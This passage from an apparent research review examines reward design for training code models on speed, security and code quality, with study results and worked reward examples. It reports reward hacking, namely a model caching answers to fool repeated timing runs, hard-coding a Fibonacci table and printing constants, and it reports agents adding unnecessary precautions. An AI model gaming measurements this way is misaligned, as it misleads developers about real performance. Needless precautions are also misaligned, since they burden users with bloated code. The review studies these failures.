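| Correct, twice as fast | 0.59 |
| Correct, almost instant | 0.68 |

This additive reward sets the efficiency term to zero for any program that fails, so a fast wrong program can't outscore a slow correct one. The additive reward that lowered correctness in Chambon and colleagues' experiments had no such rule.

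Du and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with GRPO on 984 LeetCode problems and tested it on 300 others. After ten rounds of revision, it solved 61.7% of the test problems, compared with 28.0% for the original model. Its average speed ranking against human solutions rose from 12.4% to 45.2%. Failed programs appear to count as zero in that average, so part of the rise comes from solving more problems. Dividing by the share solved gives an average ranking for working programs of about 44% before training and 73% after.

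Some of the gain came from repeated revision. The trained model's pass@1 seems to have risen from 47% to 62% over the rounds of revision, while the original model's score comes from direct answers. Correctness and speed improved together, but because Du and colleagues didn't train a version without the efficiency term, the experiment can't show whether correctness would have improved more without pressure for speed.

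They also compared each program's running time with the full range of human solutions. The table shows the percentage of test problems in each category, with Afterburner measured after eight rounds.

| Model | Faster than every human solution | Within the human range | Slower than every human solution | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.67 | 27.00 | 0.33 | 72.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 1.67 | 58.33 | 0.67 | 39.33 |
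| Afterburner (3B) | 8.00 | 46.33 | 7.33 | 38.33 |

The share of programs slower than every human solution rose from 0.33% to 7.33%, or from one problem to 22. Afterburner solved more problems than the original model, but that does not fully explain the increase, because the untrained 7-billion-parameter model solved almost as many as Afterburner and only two of its programs were this slow. Many of the 22 may still be problems that the original model failed, in which case a very slow solution is an improvement.

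Du and colleagues attribute it to the wider exploration that also produced the record-fast programs. The reward may also have contributed, because it measures improvement over the old program rather than over human solutions. Halving the running time of an inefficient program therefore earns as much as halving that of an efficient one, and repairing a failing program earns at least 0.4 however slow the repaired program is.

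### Training for correctness first

Another approach is to make a model more reliable before applying pressure for speed. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried this at Alibaba's Qwen team with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, in *Towards Better Correctness and Efficiency in Code Generation*. The paper they published at the AAAI conference in 2026 has the same title, method and results, and cites the 2025 text as its extended version, so it doesn't count as a replication.

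The first stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of programs and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. In 90% of the pairs, one program is correct and the other is wrong. In the remaining 10%, both are correct but one is faster. The second stage is reinforcement learning with a reward for speed.

Under that reward, a program that fails a test receives 0, and a correct one receives between 1 and 2, depending on how its instruction count compares with those of the other correct programs in its group. The slowest receives 1. The fastest receives 1 plus the logarithm of the ratio of the slowest program's instruction count to its own, up to a maximum of 2. With natural logarithms, a program that needs half as many instructions as the slowest receives 1.69. Counting processor instructions instead of seconds avoids much of the timing noise, and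 the logarithm gives nearly identical programs nearly identical rewards.

GRPO partly undoes this last property when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If four of eight correct programs earn 1.00 and four earn 1.01, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1, while RLOO gives about −0.006 and +0.006. When Feng and colleagues compared the two algorithms, GRPO improved speed faster, but its correctness began to decline after five to ten passes through the training data. RLOO's correctness was more stable. Rounding the rewards, which removes tiny differences, made GRPO's correctness about as stable as RLOO's. This supports the explanation that GRPO magnified errors in the speed measurements.

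The table shows results on two benchmarks, EvalPerf and Mercury. The speed scores rank programs against reference solutions, and higher is better.

| Training | EvalPerf, speed | EvalPerf, pass@1 | Mercury, speed | Mercury, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6 | 77.5 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| GRPO | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.2 | 87.5 |
| RLOO | 82.0 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| DPO | 88.5 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 84.4 |
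| DPO, then GRPO | 87.4 | 84.3 | 80.5 | 88.8 |
| DPO, then RLOO | 88.8 | 84.3 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

(The paper doesn't name the algorithm behind the fifth row, but another result in the same comparison matches the GRPO row exactly.) Starting from the DPO model helped both algorithms on all four measures. With that start, GRPO and RLOO had the same pass@1 on EvalPerf and differed by only two points on Mercury, about five of its 256 problems. The starting point therefore seems to matter more than the algorithm, although the paper reports no repeated runs.

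Pressure for speed alone gave worse correctness in the first stage too. When every DPO pair consisted of two correct programs, pass@1 on Mercury was 77.3%, compared with 87.1% when every pair was about correctness. The speed scores were almost the same. Pairs of correct programs never include a wrong program as the worse choice, so training on them alone does nothing to stop the model from writing more wrong programs.

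Training the base version of the model with test inputs that separate fast algorithms from slow ones raised its Mercury speed score from 76.9 to 80.6 but also lowered pass@1 from 90.7% to 88.8%. Zheng and colleagues found a trade-off in the same direction, but the evidence here is weak. The paper reporting these results gives identical scores, to two decimal places, for the base and instruction-tuned models trained without these inputs, so one set is probably a copying error.

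### Speed-ups that disappear on inspection

Feng and colleagues read their model's programs and found two tricks that raised the speed score without a better algorithm. Their system ran each program several times on the same input to get stable measurements. The model added a cache, so every run after the first looked up the stored answer. In the other trick, a program for computing Fibonacci numbers contained a table of the answers up to the thirtieth. It passed the available tests but would have failed on any larger input.

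The table is ordinary hard-coding, and new test inputs would expose it. The cache is harder to rule out because the program is correct on every input and caching is often good practice. It is misleading here only because the measurement repeats the same call, so starting a new process for each timed run would remove the advantage.

### When speed costs correctness

The trade-off is strongest when a model can solve a problem by brute force but can't reliably write the faster algorithm, and weak or absent when it can do both. A developer could estimate this before training by sampling programs for each problem and scoring them under both a generous time limit and the intended one. If many programs pass under the generous limit but almost none pass under the intended one, a penalty for slowness is likely to produce wrong answers on that problem. Those problems could keep a looser limit until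 the model improves.

The same double scoring would make published results easier to compare. Chambon and colleagues measured correctness and speed separately, so readers can check their tables for a loss of slow but correct programs. Zheng and colleagues used a single solve rate with strict tests, so detecting that loss in their results would require the extra reruns.

Feng and colleagues came closest to avoiding the trade-off. Their second stage raised the speed score on Mercury by 2.4 points and pass@1 by 6.4 points over the DPO model. But that stage also rewarded correctness, and they did not run it without the speed bonus, so pass@1 may have risen despite the pressure for speed.

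All three studies used short, contest-style problems, where larger inputs make the tests progressively stricter. Zheng and colleagues note that repository work and GPU kernels (routines that run on graphics processors) would first need a comparable scale of strictness, such as the strength of the test suite or the required performance.

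## Penalties for insecure, unclear or hard-to-maintain code

Timing two correct programs shows which is faster, but readability has no comparable measure, and a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it. A penalty for such faults has to imitate human judgement, so it can be no more reliable than that judgement. In open-source software, the judgement that matters is that of the maintainers, who run a project and decide whether to merge proposed changes.

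### What reviewers reject in code that passes its tests

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per issue on average. The agent never saw the developers' tests, and its code passed them in 38% of attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 issues and found none ready to merge.

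Four of the 15 patches passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code. One also had a mistake in its main logic that the tests had missed. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a developer would need for the whole job.

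Four patches is a small sample, and METR's staff don't maintain either project. For a larger study, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, and METR did not tell them who or what had written each one. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the benchmark's tests, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions.

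Some of these rejections were for reasons other than code quality. Maintainers could reject a patch because it didn't fix the issue, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example verbose or out of line with the project's conventions. A patch that doesn't fix the issue is a false positive, and better tests could catch it. Only the rejections for poor code justify a separate quality signal. GPT-5's patches had markedly more code-quality problems than those of Anthropic's models, and the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

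The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after review. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models couldn't write acceptable patches.

### How far reviewers agree

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. With so few patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. When METR asked how much progress each patch made towards being mergeable, the human patches averaged about 90%. The reviewers apparently recognised good work but disagreed with the earlier reviewers about the final details. A reward based on a graded score might therefore be less noisy than one based on the decision to accept or reject.

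METR adjusted for this strictness by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%. The adjustment is fair only if reviewers are as strict about human patches as about AI ones.

This noise would weaken the training signal. If all 47 human patches deserved to be merged, and maintainers accepted 68% of good patches and no bad ones, the average difference in reward between good and bad patches would be 68% of what it should be. Personal taste may do more harm than random noise, because a policy can learn one reviewer's habits.

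*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement between raters more directly. The benchmark tests whether coding agents take unnecessary precautions, such as guarding against an error that cannot happen. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 agent runs on a five-point scale, with two ratings per run. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when raters always agree, was 0.76. That is good agreement for a matter of judgement, but the runs had all completed their tasks and half of them contained an unnecessary precaution, so the raters saw clearer contrasts than they would in an ordinary review.

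Code that reviewers approve may still need fixing later. *Who Finishes the Job* (2026) followed 6,774 merged changes by AI agents and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human changes in the same repositories. When merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked nearly the same as the rest. Rewarding a model for approval would do little to discourage faults that reviewers can't see.

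### Automatic stand-ins for a reviewer

Human reviewers are too slow and expensive to judge the thousands of programs in a training run, so developers use software instead. A linter, such as Pylint, checks code without running it. A security scanner searches for risky constructs, such as Python's `eval`, which runs text as code. Complexity measures count branches and loops, and some give extra weight to nesting. Length measures count lines or tokens. A language model can also grade a program against a written list of criteria.

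A designer who penalises code using linters or scanners has to choose whether to count issues per program or per thousand lines. The first penalises long programs, and the second lets a policy reduce its penalty by adding harmless lines. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by five AI agents and found that the apparent differences between agents largely disappeared once it divided the number of issues by the size of the change.

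Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol grade the readability and maintainability of generated code. The models agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. The rank correlation with the average of two human raters was 0.72 for Claude and 0.74 for GPT, and the correlation between the two models was 0.72. Kadam controlled for length because language-model judges tend to prefer longer answers, a bias that a policy could exploit by writing more.

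### SecureCodeRL and a reward with four parts

Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, combine a staged reward for correctness with a score from Bandit, a security scanner for Python:

*R* = 0.6 *R*(function) + 0.4 *R*(security)

*R*(security) is 1 for a program with no findings and falls towards 0 as findings accumulate. *R*(function) is 0 for code that doesn't parse, 0.2 for code that parses, 0.4 for code that runs without an error and 0.6 for code that prints anything. Passing *k* of *T* tests raises it to 0.6 + 0.4*k*/*T*. The total reward is then:

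| Program | No findings | Worst security score |
|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0.40 | – |
| Parses but crashes | 0.52 | 0.12 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Prints a wrong answer | 0.76 | 0.36 |
| Passes every test | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A program that prints "0" and has no security findings earns 0.76, while a correct program with the worst security score earns 0.60. The larger weight on function is meant to put correctness first, but the credit given to failed programs cancels that effect. This reward would therefore encourage models to print constants, as the Agnostics model learned to do.

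Sijwali and Saha trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct with PPO and tested each version on 20 problems. The best version wrote valid Python for 12 of them, compared with nine for the supervised model, and passed at least one test on only one problem. Two other PPO versions wrote three and five valid programs. Bandit found no security issues in any version's code, so the security score was always 1 and the results don't show whether the penalty works. Sijwali and Saha acknowledge this and call the study a pilot.

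The perfect security scores are also misleading, because code that doesn't parse has no findings. A scanner score means little unless it covers only programs that work. One PPO version wrote valid Python only 15% of the time and still counted as 100% secure. The comparison of larger models has the same problem. StarCoder2-7B wrote valid code 20.2% of the time and was 99.7% clean, while DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model wrote valid code 83.4% of the time and was 96.3% clean.

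The reported average rewards don't fit the formula either. If 45% of the supervised model's programs parsed and all were clean, its average should be at least 0.45, but the paper gives 0.40. That figure would fit a plain pass rate, so it is unclear which reward the experiment used.

A paper for the ICML 2026 conference uses safer weights. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, add up several scores at each token:

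*R*ₜ = *λ*(syntax) *R*(syntax) + *λ*(lint) *R*(lint) + *λ*(KL) *R*(KL) + Σ *λ*ᵢ *R*ᵢ

The linter, Ruff, checks for style problems, common logical mistakes and possible vulnerabilities. The KL term keeps the model close to its starting point, and the final sum contains whatever terms the task requires. For general Python, the weights were 0.7 for passing the unit tests and 0.1 each for syntax, the linter and matching a reference solution's data flow. For robot programs, they were 0.8 for success in a simulator and 0.1 each for syntax and the linter. If every score runs from 0 to 1, a wrong Python program can get at most 0.3 from the quality terms, so it can't outscore a correct one, which gets at least 0.7.

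Where possible, the system assigns each score to the tokens responsible for it, so a linter warning lowers the reward for the line that triggered it. Test results apply equally to every token of the program, so longer programs may receive more total reward. Aghadavoodi Jolfaei and colleagues list this length bias as a problem for future work.

After training on 5,000 Python examples, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B's pass@1 rose from 46.0% to 65.3% on MBPP and from 41.3% to 55.6% on MBPP+, which has more tests. On 80 robot tasks, the number of programs that Python could not run fell from 77 to 11, and the number that completed the task rose from zero to 14. A model with 7 billion parameters completed 30 tasks without this training.

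These results cover only correctness and running in the simulator. The paper doesn't report whether linter warnings or vulnerabilities became rarer, and it has no comparison without the linter term. Because tests carry 70% of the weight, training on tests alone might have done as well.

### A short function and a guarded one

Even an accurate measure can penalise the wrong program. Here are two solutions to the two-largest-numbers problem:

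```python
# Short
def top_two(xs):
    return sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:2]

# Guarded
def top_two(xs):
    if xs is None or len(xs) < 2:
        return None
    try:
        return sorted(xs, reverse=True)[:2]
    except TypeError:
        return None
```

Both are correct, since they return the same answer for every list of two or more integers. They differ only on inputs that the specification rules out. Given `None`, `[7]` and `[3, "x", 1]`, the short function crashes twice and the guarded one never does. Suppose one designer subtracts 0.02 for each line of code and another subtracts 0.1 for each crash on these inputs:

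| Reward | Short | Guarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tests and length penalty | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Tests and crash penalty | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Tests and both penalties | 0.76 | 0.86 |

With both penalties, the short function gets the higher reward only if the penalty for a crash is less than 2.5 times the penalty per line. Under GRPO, making both penalties small doesn't avoid having to choose how to weigh crashes against length, because the size of a penalty cancels out in a group that contains only these two functions.

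Which function is better depends on the code around it. If the list comes straight from a web form, the guarded function may keep the service from failing on a bad entry. If the only caller has already checked the list, the guards do nothing unless that caller has a bug. Then they can do harm, because the function returns `None` and the program fails later, far from the cause. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) includes a written instruction to check inputs at the entry point, keep guards few, and treat a check that rejects valid input as a new bug. A reward based only on the function's code can't account for where the entry point is.

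In one task from METR's 2025 review, an agent had to write a function that cuts a string without splitting emoji or accented characters. Its function passed all 26 tests and did the same thing as the human version, but it included redundant type checks and reimplemented a function the library already had. METR counted the verbose code against the patch, along with missing tests, poor documentation and formatting problems.

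ParanoiaEval tests this dependence on context with 200 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair are identical except that one includes a fact that makes a precaution unnecessary, such as that the type system already excludes invalid input. Across eight models, including the fact cut the share of runs with the precaution from 48.4% to 24.2%. The share fell most, from 78.5% to 26.4%, when the user's instruction set a limit, for example on how much to test. It fell only from 39.2% to 30.2% when something in the project showed that the failure could not happen, as with the caller that has already checked the list.

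Ordinary tests rarely catch unnecessary precautions, since 92.7% of the runs with one completed their task. Developers, however, would have accepted 38% of these runs as they were, compared with 78% of runs without an unnecessary precaution. The precautions included extra backups and repeated checks as well as extra code, so these figures don't measure bloated code alone.

### Does training on tests make code defensive?

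In October 2025, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in a post, cited by Luo and colleagues, that reinforcement learning had left language models "mortally terrified of exceptions". Many programmers have seen code that fits this description, but his post includes no measurements.

A plausible mechanism is that a binary test reward doesn't penalise extra lines. If a guard makes a program pass a hidden test even slightly more often than it breaks a valid case, training favours the guard, however much it clutters the code. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* uses the same logic when it instructs the model to prepare for unusual inputs "because the hidden tests probe exactly those".

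The available measurements describe finished models, and their results are mixed. ParanoiaEval found unnecessary precautions in 11.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 58.7% for Claude Opus 5, but the two models differ in many ways besides their exposure to test rewards. Kadam's review cites one study in which agents' code was 2.3 times as verbose as code from 473 open-source projects, and another in which models wrote shorter but more complicated code than the reference solutions. Kadam also notes that nobody seems to have directly measured whether models that reason at length write longer code.

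Reinforcement learning can also strip code down. The speed-trained models of Chambon and colleagues dropped class wrappers partly because the training tests accepted code without them. To measure the effect of test rewards, a researcher would have to compare the same model before and after training on them, counting the guards and lines in the programs that pass.

### Penalise the faults, or leave them to selection and review?

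One argument for penalties in training is that much working code is insecure. In BaxBench, which tests generated web back ends, exploits succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. In SusVibes, a benchmark built from real repositories, current agents wrote working but insecure code on about four in ten tasks. Asking for better code does not reliably help. When Kadam instructed four models to write good code and gave them a single attempt, all four produced more maintainability issues per thousand lines than without the instruction.

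Kadam, working alone at a software company, also ran the most relevant training experiment. He or she used GRPO to train two versions of Google's Gemma 4, rewarding a program only when it passed the tests with no warnings from Pylint, Bandit or a third tool. This applies the collapsed reward to quality, since a working program with one warning counts as a failure. For comparison, the trained and untrained models each wrote four programs per problem, and software picked each model's best one using the visible tests and the same tools.

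| Measure | Gemma 4 31B, selection only | Gemma 4 31B, trained | Gemma 4 26B, selection only | Gemma 4 26B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainability issues per 1,000 lines | 19.2 | 12.9 | 20.7 | 14.0 |
| Programs with a security finding | 35.6% | 27.7% | 38.3% | 28.9% |
| Complexity per function | 8.9 | 8.4 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Judge's score, from 1 to 5 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.44 |
| Working and secure on BaxBench | 40.1% | 38.2% | 37.1% | 38.5% |

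The gains are clear in the first two rows, which come from an analyser that draws on the same kinds of findings as the reward. In the other rows, only the judge's score for the smaller model improved by more than the margin of error. Human raters saw no reliable difference. Correctness on recent contest problems fell by about one point for each model, which is within the margin of error. Kadam did not train a version on test results alone, so even the drop in findings can't be attributed entirely to the penalty.

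The same table also provides an argument for rewarding correctness alone. Selection had already lowered the larger model's maintainability issues from 26.5 to 19.2 per thousand lines without changing its parameters, and users can change the selection criteria for each project. Maintainability and security also rose with general capability across the 13 current models that Kadam tested. That correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers don't fully disclose how they trained those models, and some may have used quality rewards.

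Fewer scanner findings don't always mean fewer real vulnerabilities. When Kadam had the larger Gemma model revise its code using the tools' findings, 15.4% of its programs had a security finding, compared with 35.6% under selection. But only 38.4% worked and withstood BaxBench's attacks, no better than the 40.1% under selection. The judge also preferred the code chosen by selection. These results are a good reason not to use the number of scanner findings as the main security reward.

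A successful attack is better evidence of a fault than a warning, and a developer could treat it as a failed test. The program would then lose its credit for correctness, and the developer wouldn't have to decide how many points to deduct for a vulnerability. Neither SecureCodeRL nor Kadam's training run tried this. Code length and defensive checks don't suit a pass-or-fail test because the right amount depends on the project. The ParanoiaEval results also suggest that a clear limit in the user's instruction already prevents much of the excess code.
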